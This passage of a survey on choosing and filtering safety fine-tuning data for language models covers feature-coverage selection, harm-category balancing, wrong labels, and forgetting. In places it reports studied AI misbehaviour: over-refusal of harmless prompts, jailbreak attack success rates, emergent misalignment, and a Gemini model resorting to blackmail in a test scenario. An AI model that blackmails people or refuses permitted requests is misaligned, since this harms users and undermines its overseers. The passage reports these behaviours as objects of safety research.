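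(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT ≤ OPT/e

The greedy set thus covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set covers. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. The guarantee applies only to the number of features covered, so its value for safety depends on how well the features were chosen.

### How Less is Safer finds safety features

Li and colleagues used greedy coverage to build Less is Safer, their dataset of 2,400 examples. Half the examples use harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a synthetic set of about 19,000. The other half use harmless prompts that look harmful, each with a helpful but cautious answer.

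The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Because only a few are active at a time, many features correspond to something a person can name, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. Li and colleagues used a public autoencoder with 131,072 features that takes its input from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt contains a feature if the feature is active on any of the prompt's tokens.

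Many features have nothing to do with safety. Some respond to punctuation or programming syntax, for example. To filter these out, Li and colleagues measured the share p of prompts that contain each feature, once in the safety data and once in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The feature's score is

score = log[p_safety / (1 − p_safety)] − log[p_general / (1 − p_general)]

with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The logarithms favour rare but distinctive features. A feature found in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores about 3.0. One found in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4, although the difference in percentage points is five times as large.

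The method counts every feature with a positive score as safety-related. This rule is very lenient and accepted 54,390 of the 77,291 features active in TRIDENT-Edge. A language model given the features' descriptions labelled only 7,509 of those 54,390 as safety-related. One of the fifty highest-scoring features is about pedicures and beauty treatments. The method therefore partly rewards topic variety in general. Even so, the 1,200 selected prompts covered 91.7% of the features that the language model labelled safety-related, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts.

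At each step, the algorithm chooses the prompt with the most new features per word. Long prompts activate more features because they contain more text, so a greedy algorithm that ignored length would fill the set with long jailbreaks. In Li and colleagues' example, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth, while a 212-word prompt that justifies violent protest three times ranked 18,773rd. But dividing by length loses the 63% guarantee. If only one prompt is allowed, the algorithm chooses a one-word prompt with one feature over a hundred-word prompt with 99.

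### What the results show about redundancy

Li and colleagues trained two models on their dataset, on three larger datasets, and on random samples of 2,400 examples from each of the larger ones. All runs used the same settings. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over six tests with harmful prompts, and the share of harmless prompts answered, averaged over five tests.

| Training data | Llama: safe | Llama: harmless answered | Qwen: safe | Qwen: harmless answered |
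|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7% | 48.0% | 94.9% | 64.6% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 59.7% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 96.9% | 52.2% | 95.8% | 64.7% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 97.5% | 49.3% | 96.1% | 62.6% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% | 89.9% | 71.5% |

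The random samples give the clearest evidence of redundancy. Training the Llama model on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge gave 97.7% safe responses, and training it on all 19,000 gave 98.0%, so the remaining seven-eighths of the dataset added 0.3 percentage points. How much a developer can remove depends on both the pool and the model, however. On the Qwen model, the full TRIDENT-Edge set cut unsafe responses from 5.1% to 2.8%, and on the Llama model, the full WildJailbreak set cut them from 17.7% to 10.7%.

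Less is Safer has the best combined F1 score, but not the best safety results. After training on its examples, the Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 9.7% of harmful prompts, nearly twice the rate after training on random TRIDENT-Edge examples. The F1 score is higher because the model answers far more harmless prompts. But half of the Less is Safer examples teach the model to answer harmless prompts, while the TRIDENT sets have no such examples, so the table doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of adding a different kind of data.

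In an ablation, Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 selected harmful prompts alone. It gave 97.9% safe responses and answered 43.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 97.7% and 48.0% when trained on random examples from the same source. Feature-based selection of harmful prompts therefore made almost no difference at this size, and the advantage in the main table comes from the harmless-looking half of the data.

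How the harmless-looking prompts were chosen may matter too. Li and colleagues built a version with the same two halves, but chose the prompts using only the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related. The Llama model then answered 60.9% of harmless prompts instead of 72.3%. The comparison is a little uncertain, because a language model also rewrote these prompts and the researchers built each version only once.

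Selection did make a difference in another experiment. The team used each of five methods to choose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core and trained the Llama model on each set. The table gives unsafe response rates over all six tests, then separately for the jailbreak and plain parts of the two tests that have both.

| Selection | All tests | Jailbreaks | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% | 22.0% | 5.8% |
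| Lowest coverage | 13.2% | 24.1% | 4.5% |
| Clusters of embeddings | 12.2% | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| Greedy coverage | 10.9% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Greedy coverage per word | 8.9% | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Greedy selection by coverage per word did best overall, and dividing by length fixed the weakness of ordinary greedy selection on plain requests. But the set chosen for the lowest coverage did about as well as the random one, when it should have done clearly worse if coverage were the main cause. Li and colleagues still take its poor result as evidence that coverage matters. Prompt length may explain part of the pattern, since prompts with few features are probably short and plain.

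Li and colleagues also used unusually gentle training settings in this experiment, with a learning rate one tenth of that in the main comparison, partly because these settings made differences between datasets clearer. With the stronger settings, training on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Core examples left only 3.1% of responses unsafe, so there was much less for selection to improve. Good selection may matter most when training is very limited. The experiment didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more often in general.

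### The training cost of Less is Safer

Li and colleagues report 0.99 GPU-hours for Less is Safer, 11.5 for TRIDENT-Core and 289.2 for WildJailbreak. The two larger figures are for the original papers' recipes, not the runs in the main table. TRIDENT's recipe goes through the data seven times instead of twice and updates only a small set of added parameters. WildJailbreak's recipe mixes in a large general instruction dataset, so its total includes more than safety training.

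A fairer estimate applies the GPU time per example from Less is Safer to the other datasets. If examples were equally long, two passes would take about 11 GPU-hours for TRIDENT-Core and 108 for WildJailbreak. The saving is still large, but it comes from the size of the set. Any 2,400 examples of similar length, including random ones, would take about one GPU-hour. Selection is worthwhile only if it gives a better model than a random set of the same size. Scoring is fast, at 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, or about 18 minutes on one GPU for the roughly 99,000 candidates.

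### Balancing refusals across harm categories

Behaviour-aware sampling, the method from Pham and colleagues that served as a baseline for DataRx, is a simpler form of coverage because it needs no access to a model's hidden states. It considers both the behaviour each example shows and its category of harm, and selects refusals balanced across the categories.

A classifier sorted the examples into four types, based on whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. A dataset described as safe can contain all four. In the pool the team used, one example refuses to outline how to steal from Starbucks, while another responds to a harmless request about robbery laws in Kentucky as if the user were planning a robbery. When they added 50 random examples of one type at a time to ordinary fine-tuning data, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

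The table shows the average harm score of Llama 2 7B's responses, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm), for different numbers of safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Selection | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced by category | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
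| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Most typical of each category | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Balancing the harm categories and including refusals each helped, mainly with 100 to 250 examples. With 1,000 examples, even a random sample includes plenty of refusals from most categories, and the methods perform almost the same.

The last row shows the results of picking the examples closest to the centre of each category. With up to 150 examples, this beat a balanced random draw. From 250 on it did worse than the balanced draw, and by 500 it also did worse than random selection. Typical examples are useful when there is room for only a few of each kind, but beyond that they repeat one another. Sorscher and colleagues found a similar switch in image classifiers, where easy examples were best only when data was scarce.

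Pham and colleagues' main result is that 0.05% more data reduced harm by up to 41%. The 41% matches the drop from 2.37 to 1.39 that a related method achieved with 100 refusals, picked by their similarity to labelled BeaverTails examples. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, ten times the stated amount, and 100 random examples already reduced the score by 22%. The 1.39 also comes from a single run, and the same method scored slightly worse, 1.44, with 150 examples. The 33% reduction from 100 balanced refusals is more dependable because the team averaged it over repeated draws.

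### Varied prompts with uniform responses

Less is Safer measures variety only in the prompts, but supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the responses. If 1,200 prompts about different harms all have responses that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't", a filter that compares only prompts will not find the repetition.

Liu and colleagues measured repetition in the responses of three safety datasets by calculating the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. WildJailbreak was the most repetitive, with a share of 4.8%, compared with 10.3% in the safety part of the Tülu 3 dataset and 15.2% in WildGuardMix. They conclude that responses follow a few patterns even when the prompts vary. They attribute this partly to the task, because a refusal has to be direct and unambiguous, which leaves few ways to word it.

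They link this uniformity to over-refusal. When they raised the share of safety examples in the training data from 0% to 40%, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 63% to 84%. However, this change added both more refusals and more repetition to the training data, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

Although the prompts in Less is Safer were carefully varied, many of its responses also share a stock ending. In the harmless-looking half of the data, 65.2% of the responses end with a sentence of the form "I hope this ... helps". After training, the Llama model ended 20% of its safe replies to one set of jailbreak prompts the same way. Models trained only on harmful prompts never did, so the phrase had spread from the harmless-looking requests to the jailbreak prompts.

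In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safety responses with four levels of variety, from one fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on more varied responses gave a higher share of safe responses and lost that safety more slowly when later trained on other data. So varying the wording can help even if, as Liu and colleagues argue, the task limits how far it can go.

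Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the prompts fixed and removed the stock apology from each refusal, leaving only the explanation of why the request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 71% of the harmless prompts in XSTest instead of 39%. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one set but rose from 2% to 6% on another. The model answered 80% of the harmless prompts after training on explanations that named the specific harm, and 66% after training on generic ones. Specific explanations also make the responses less repetitive, because they can't be copied unchanged from one prompt to the next.

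## Removing wrong or low-quality generated examples

Failure rates, hidden-state scores and coverage can all identify examples that a model can learn something new from, but they don't measure whether those examples are correct. An example with a wrong label or a bad reference response often looks hard because the model's answer is better and doesn't match it.

For example, a pool might wrongly label WildJailbreak's harmless question about bacteria in raw sushi as harmful and pair it with a refusal. Suppose the target model answers the question in all 64 rollouts. If the judge relies on the label and only checks whether the model refused, it records a failure rate of 100%, and the question goes to the top of the ranking. Training on it then teaches the model to refuse a harmless question.

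A bad reference response distorts scores based on loss or gradients in the same way. If the reference response to a request for a phishing email is the email itself, a model that reliably refuses gives that text a low probability, so the gradient is large. DataRx ranks such an example low, as it did the one about slipping an insect into someone's food. But it would rank the sushi example near the top, because the reference response refuses and the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' restriction to harmful requests would prevent this only if something had already identified the sushi question as harmless.

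### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose that 2% of a pool of 1,000 examples are wrong, and that a difficulty score rates 90% of the wrong examples and 10% of the correct ones as hard. Selecting the hard examples then gives 18 wrong examples and 98 correct ones, so about 16% of the selected examples are wrong, almost eight times the rate in the full pool.

In general, if a share w of the pool is wrong, and the score ranks a share a of the wrong examples and a share b of the correct ones as hard, then

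share of the hard subset that is wrong = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

The table shows this share with *a* fixed at 90%. The last column uses a stricter cutoff, for a pool whose wrong examples are mostly at the very top of the ranking.

| Wrong examples in the pool | 10% of correct examples rank as hard | 2% of correct examples rank as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| 2% | 16% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 83% |

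So an error rate that hardly matters when a developer trains on the whole pool can ruin a small selection from it. In the 2% case, a judge that removed 80% of the wrong examples and 5% of the correct ones would cut the share of errors in the hard subset from 16% to about 4%. This estimate optimistically assumes that the judge is as accurate on hard examples as on easy ones. If it caught only half of the wrong examples in that subset, about 9% of the remaining examples would still be wrong.

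Human checks are also limited because people disagree about which examples are wrong. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), two raters reviewed suspect pairs from a set of 200 examples used to train refusals. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Wrong responses in BeaverTails

Wrong examples, such as those in BeaverTails, can make a model much less safe. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama3-8B's attack success rate, and raising their proportion in the training mix made the models even less safe.

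*CourtGuard* (2026) points out that BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so a harmful question with a refusal counts as safe. Many other datasets label the question alone. A developer who confuses the two conventions could throw away good refusals, or keep harmful answers because the question looked harmless.

A selection rule that favours a dataset's errors can make a model less safe, even if the dataset is fairly clean. Random examples from Aegis made Llama3-8B safer, but when Zhang and colleagues chose the Aegis examples with the longest responses, its attack success rate was 53.7%, compared with 20.2% with no safety data. This may have happened because refusals are short and harmful answers are long, so the rule collected whatever harmful answers the dataset contained. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that long responses carry no stronger a refusal signal than short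 ones. That seems less likely, because it could explain why the examples didn't help but not why they made the model much less safe.

The obvious remedy is to keep only refusals of harmful requests. Pham and colleagues did this with BeaverTails and got better results than with the full set. Another option is to keep the prompts and replace the responses. *Representation Noising* (2024) needed a safe answer to every unsafe question in BeaverTails, so it used Llama 2 to write new responses and a classifier to check them.

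Zhang and colleagues also tested two rewriting methods. Llama3-8B's attack success rate was 21.5% with BeaverTails responses that the target model had rewritten, and 20.5% with examples that Llama 2 had paraphrased to match the fine-tuning task. Rewriting undid nearly all the damage on this model, but left it no safer than using no safety data. The target model's rewrites were much less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rate was 35.4%, compared with 50.1% for the original responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the closer match between the safety data and the rest of the training data. The rewriting models may also have replaced some harmful answers with refusals, which would also lower the attack success rate.

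### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, combined quality filtering with several other steps to build a very small dataset for reasoning models. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and reduced them to 1,000 training examples:

1. They removed near-duplicates using word sequences, word frequencies and embeddings, which left 40,961 instructions. They also removed instructions that resembled their test questions.
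2. GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more of eight categories of harm. The team set aside instructions that fitted none of them, including some that weren't harmful.
3. The team wrote a policy for each category, with rules for when to refuse and what else to offer. DeepSeek-R1 received each instruction with the matching policy, reasoned about how the policy applied, and wrote an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether they used only the relevant rules, and on the logic of the reasoning. Only the 2,368 examples with a 10 on all three went further.
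5. To balance the set, the team multiplied the share of examples from the same source by the share in the same category. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest product until 1,000 were left.

The fourth step removed 94% of the examples that reached it. This filter selects for quality well beyond correctness, so a removed example that scored 9 for safety could still be a good refusal.

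Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Across four safety tests, the average share of safe responses rose by 40 percentage points. The gain was 54.5 points on the smallest model and 27.7 on the largest, which was much safer before training. After training, all five models gave safe responses at least 90% of the time.

Average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The change ranged from a 3-point drop on the 7B model to a 1.3-point gain on the 32B model, and much of this is probably noise. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and two of those questions account for 1.3 points of the 7B model's drop.

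To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wang and colleagues also trained two of the models on a "medium" set and on SafeChain. The medium set has 1,000 examples from the same pipeline, which the judge scored 7.7 on average. SafeChain is the set of 40,000 examples that Jiang and colleagues had filtered by the teacher's success. The table shows the average share of safe responses.

| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
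|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pipeline, medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The best evidence for the judge is the average gap of 11.9 points between the last two rows, because both sets are the same size and come from the same pipeline. However, this shows only that top-scoring examples are better than mediocre ones. Showing that the filter is better than no filter would require a comparison with a random 1,000 of the 41,000 examples, which the main paper doesn't include. It also doesn't test the balancing step or the removal of duplicates.

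Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain largely to the policy-based reasoning. But SafeChain also has a different teacher and includes many harmless requests, whereas every STAR-1 prompt is harmful. The lack of harmless prompts alone would make a model trained on STAR-1 refuse more. On XSTest, two models trained on STAR-1 averaged 68.9% for answering harmless questions. Adding 915 harmless variants of the STAR-1 prompts raised this to 78.1%, but the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

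Training on only the answers in STAR-1, without the written reasoning, lowered the share of safe responses by 36 points for the 1.5B reasoning model, 14 points for the 7B and 5 points for the 8B. But three ordinary chat models gained more safety without the reasoning, improving by an average of 14.3 points compared with 10.7 points with it. A quality score that rewards careful reasoning may therefore select the wrong examples for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

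Strict filtering can also reduce coverage. Wang and colleagues could not fully balance the final set because some categories had too few examples with perfect scores. As with SafeChain's filter, the discarded examples may be the ones a smaller model needs most.

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) judge a prompt by the responses it produces instead of by its text. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, assumes that an unclear or nonsensical prompt leads to poor responses that vary widely in quality.

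In their main experiment, they took 20,000 prompts that people had written to a chatbot. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the better and worse responses for direct preference optimisation. Yu and colleagues then kept a prompt only if it met three conditions, each with the median as the cutoff:

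- The worse response had an above-median reward.
- The worse response was longer than the median.
- The gap in reward between the two responses was below the median.

This left 4,538 prompts. Training on them gave a win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 48.4% for all 20,000 prompts. The method also did better than unfiltered sets of every size tested, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on less data. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the score on Arena-Hard, another test of helpfulness, rose from 70.5 to 82.9.

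For safety data, though, the same rule can delete the prompts that a developer wants. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer every prompt three times and counted the prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined at least once for safety reasons. By that measure, 12.27% of the original prompts (about 2,450) were unsafe, compared with 0.00% after filtering. The reward and length conditions removed most of these prompts, because the worst responses to unsafe prompts tend to be short and score badly. Yu and colleagues count this as a benefit. They were training for general helpfulness and ran no safety tests, which they leave to future work.

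A reward model built for safety, which they also suggest, would not solve the problem. Suppose that such a model scores responses from 0 to 1, and that the target model gives a harmful answer to a disguised request in 16 of its 64 rollouts. If the best refusal scores 0.9 and the worst answer 0.1, the filter removes the prompt because the lowest score is poor and the gap is large. On a solved prompt, all 64 refusals might score between 0.8 and 0.9, which satisfies both reward conditions. The filter would therefore tend to keep solved prompts and remove unsolved ones, the reverse of what failure-rate scoring does. A single harmful rollout in 64 would be enough to remove a prompt, because the method uses only the highest and lowest scores. The length condition could also remove many of the solved prompts, since refusals are short.

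Yu and colleagues also generated new prompts, using the surviving ones as examples. Using these instead of unfiltered prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 49.1% to 53.6%, and filtering the new prompts as well raised it to 60.2%. In a pipeline for safety data, the same procedure would produce new prompts that also lack harmful requests, because the generator would have none to imitate. A developer can avoid this by applying the filter only to the general part of a dataset and checking the safety part with a judge that reads the prompts and reference responses.

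### Traits that remain after their examples are gone

Developers remove examples that are wrong in themselves. They also try to remove examples that seem to teach the model some unwanted trait, even if each one looks acceptable. Two studies from 2026 found that this second kind of filtering often fails.

Rosser and Lee trained OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples from its public fine-tuning data. They started from a checkpoint that had been through pretraining and a further stage called mid-training, but did not yet act consistently as an assistant. They then looked for the examples responsible for seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

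They ranked the examples with four kinds of data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. In one, a language model scored each example. In another, a linear probe scored the model's hidden states for that example. A third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the hidden states. The most elaborate, EK-FAC, estimates each example's influence from gradients. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number at random.

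Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusal. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" near a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The printed instructions for the language-model judge may have contributed, because they told it to look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. But in another test that didn't depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee stripped every bold marker from the training data, and the trained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

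They consider two explanations. One is that the whole dataset teaches these behaviours a little at a time, so no small group of examples is responsible. The other, which they favour, is that the model had already learned the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings that persona out. Two findings support this. All the behaviours except refusal also appeared when they trained the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, although some were weaker. The mid-training data also included an earlier dataset that was the source of much of the fine-tuning data.

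This explanation is incomplete, because Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still didn't remove this behaviour. Their short training run is another limitation. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model, so some of the measured differences in behaviour may reflect how often the model acted as an assistant at all.

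### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most safety-relevant traits of the company's Gemini model to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later reinforcement learning. This gave its interpretability team reason to expect filtering the fine-tuning data to work better than it did. A June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined three of these traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

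The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, changing only the teacher, the model that had written the responses. The student doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models.

Then they looked for the prompts that mattered. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either teacher's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either response involved role-play. The team tried two changes to the set of Gemini responses:

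- When they replaced the Gemini responses to these prompts with OLMo's, the trait went away.
- When they dropped these prompts entirely, the trait stayed almost as strong as before.

Replacing a response shows the model a different way to behave in that situation. Dropping the prompt instead leaves the situation uncovered, so the model behaves in whatever way fits the rest of its training, which the team describes as neighbouring behaviour leaking in.

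They list seven possible reasons why filtering failed, and their experiments give evidence against several of them for these two traits. Changing the teacher removed the traits, so pretraining can't have fixed them permanently. The prompts stayed the same, so they can't be the main cause either. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, is unlikely because it requires both models to start from the same parameters, and these did not.

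Two explanations remain. The other responses may contain milder versions of the trait that a filter misses, or the model may learn a general assistant persona from all the remaining data, with the trait as part of it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the prompts changed but depended little on the teacher.

In one experiment on safety data, replacing OLMo's responses with Gemini's on just 89 WildGuardMix prompts increased blackmail, although these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. At least one of the two models had refused each prompt. A developer who checks each response separately could approve all 89 and still pass on a trait from the model that wrote them.

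### Where filtering worked

Filtering works when the bad examples have a distinct source. To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples, then retrained the model.

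| Method | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Hidden-state shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge, the simplest of these methods, found nearly all the bad advice and eliminated the misaligned answers. EK-FAC did little better than random removal, even though it found slightly more of the bad advice than the hidden-state method. Randomly removing half the bad advice left most of the misalignment in place, so a filter has to remove a large majority of it to help much.

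Harmful answers in a safety pool are probably closer to this case than to a general habit such as bold formatting, because a judge can identify them individually and the model doesn't learn the same behaviour from the rest of the data. That would fit the improvement Pham and colleagues saw when they kept only the refusals in BeaverTails.

Refusal was the only behaviour in OLMo's ordinary training data that Rosser and Lee could remove by filtering. Training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, and adding the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal brought it back. Needless refusals should therefore be easier to filter out than most behaviours. But correct refusals are just as easy to lose, so a filter that wrongly removes many of them can make the model less safe, and the rest of the training data won't make up for the lost examples.

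## How selection affects forgetting

A training set affects what a model forgets as well as what it learns. Researchers use the word "forgetting" for at least three different losses, and dropping solved prompts affects each one differently:

- Safety training can weaken general abilities such as mathematics. Pruning plausibly helps here, because a smaller training set may change the model less.
- Later training on an ordinary task can weaken the model's safety. This depends mostly on which task examples the developer chooses.
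- During safety training, the model may stop behaving safely on the solved prompts that the developer removed. Pruning may make this loss worse.

### General ability after safety training

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on mathematics problems by 13 points. A developer might limit such losses by training on fewer examples, which reduces the number of updates, or by taking the reference responses from the model's own rollouts, which makes the updates smaller. Both methods are based on the assumption that a model forgets more the further it drifts from its starting version.

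The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is also the basis of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. If the starting model gives response y with probability π₀(y), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y), then

KL divergence = sum over all y of π₀(y) × log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

This is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when the trained model rarely gives responses that the starting model gave often. In the invented example below, a model either answers a harmful request or refuses it in one of two wordings.

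| Response | Before training | After training on its own refusals | After training on another model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in its usual wording | 70% | 77% | 9% |
| Refusal in the other wording | 20% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.14 | 1.37 |

Both kinds of training make the model equally safe, but copying the other model's wording causes over nine times as much drift.

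*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether drift predicts forgetting. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. Any odd label counted as correct for an odd digit, so networks with very different outputs could all score perfectly. The KL divergence, measured on the digit images, explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing. The size of the parameter change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. Cutting the number of updates should therefore help only if it also keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones.

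They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning that reached the same accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the science questions, a simpler method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers preserved general ability about as well as full reinforcement learning. This suggests the benefit comes from training on the model's own responses, not from penalising wrong ones. None of these experiments involved safety training.

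The model's own responses seem to help only if they were generated recently. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained on its training task and how many it lost on average on other tasks, including two safety tests. A negative loss is a small improvement.

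| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the target model had written before training began, but the model still forgot a great deal. When two Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and did about as well on the new task as with the larger model's answers, or better.

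This matters for methods such as Gupta and colleagues', which sample the reference responses once, from the untrained model. These responses are close to the model's own behaviour at first, but become less so as the model changes. The problem may be smaller in safety training, where a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests has less to learn. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, though the model then learned less of the new task. In their experiments, the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold, so drift is a useful guide but probably doesn't fully explain forgetting.

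Another approach leaves the examples alone and changes the updates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on a few hundred general examples, some about helpfulness and some about truthfulness. From each safety gradient, they subtract the part that lies along these general gradients:

new gradient = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Here g is the safety gradient, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two general gradients. If the step is small enough, the update leaves the loss on the general examples unchanged. The general gradients change as the model changes, so the program recomputes them every few steps.

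The team applied this method, called OGPSA, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 safety examples. The table compares it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with adding 10,000 general examples to the training data. StrongReject measures safety, and the other three tests measure instruction following, factual recall and robustness to altered wording. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
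|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety examples | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| Safety and general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 75.4 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 69.7 |

OGPSA protects only the abilities represented in the general examples that the developer chooses. It recovered most of the lost instruction following and all of the lost factual recall, but made the model slightly less safe. It recovered almost none of the lost robustness, perhaps because neither set of general examples represented it.

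Across the ten tests Sun and colleagues ran, the average gain over the untrained model rose from 33.9% to 39.1%. This is an average of relative changes, so SimpleQA has a disproportionate effect on it. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.8 to 3.6, which added about 8.5 points to the average, more than the average's total rise. The separate test scores are more informative, and they support the idea that the direction of an update affects what the model forgets.

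None of these studies removes solved examples while keeping everything else the same. Yin and colleagues' 7B model lost less general knowledge after training on 700 examples than after 40,000, but it also received far fewer updates. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a set with its solved prompts removed and another on a random subset of the same size, using the same source of responses and number of updates. If both copies forgot equally little, the benefit would come from the smaller amount of training.

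### How task data weakens safety

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task, and this can weaken its safety even if the data is harmless. In one experiment, *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems. The model's share of harmful responses to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000.

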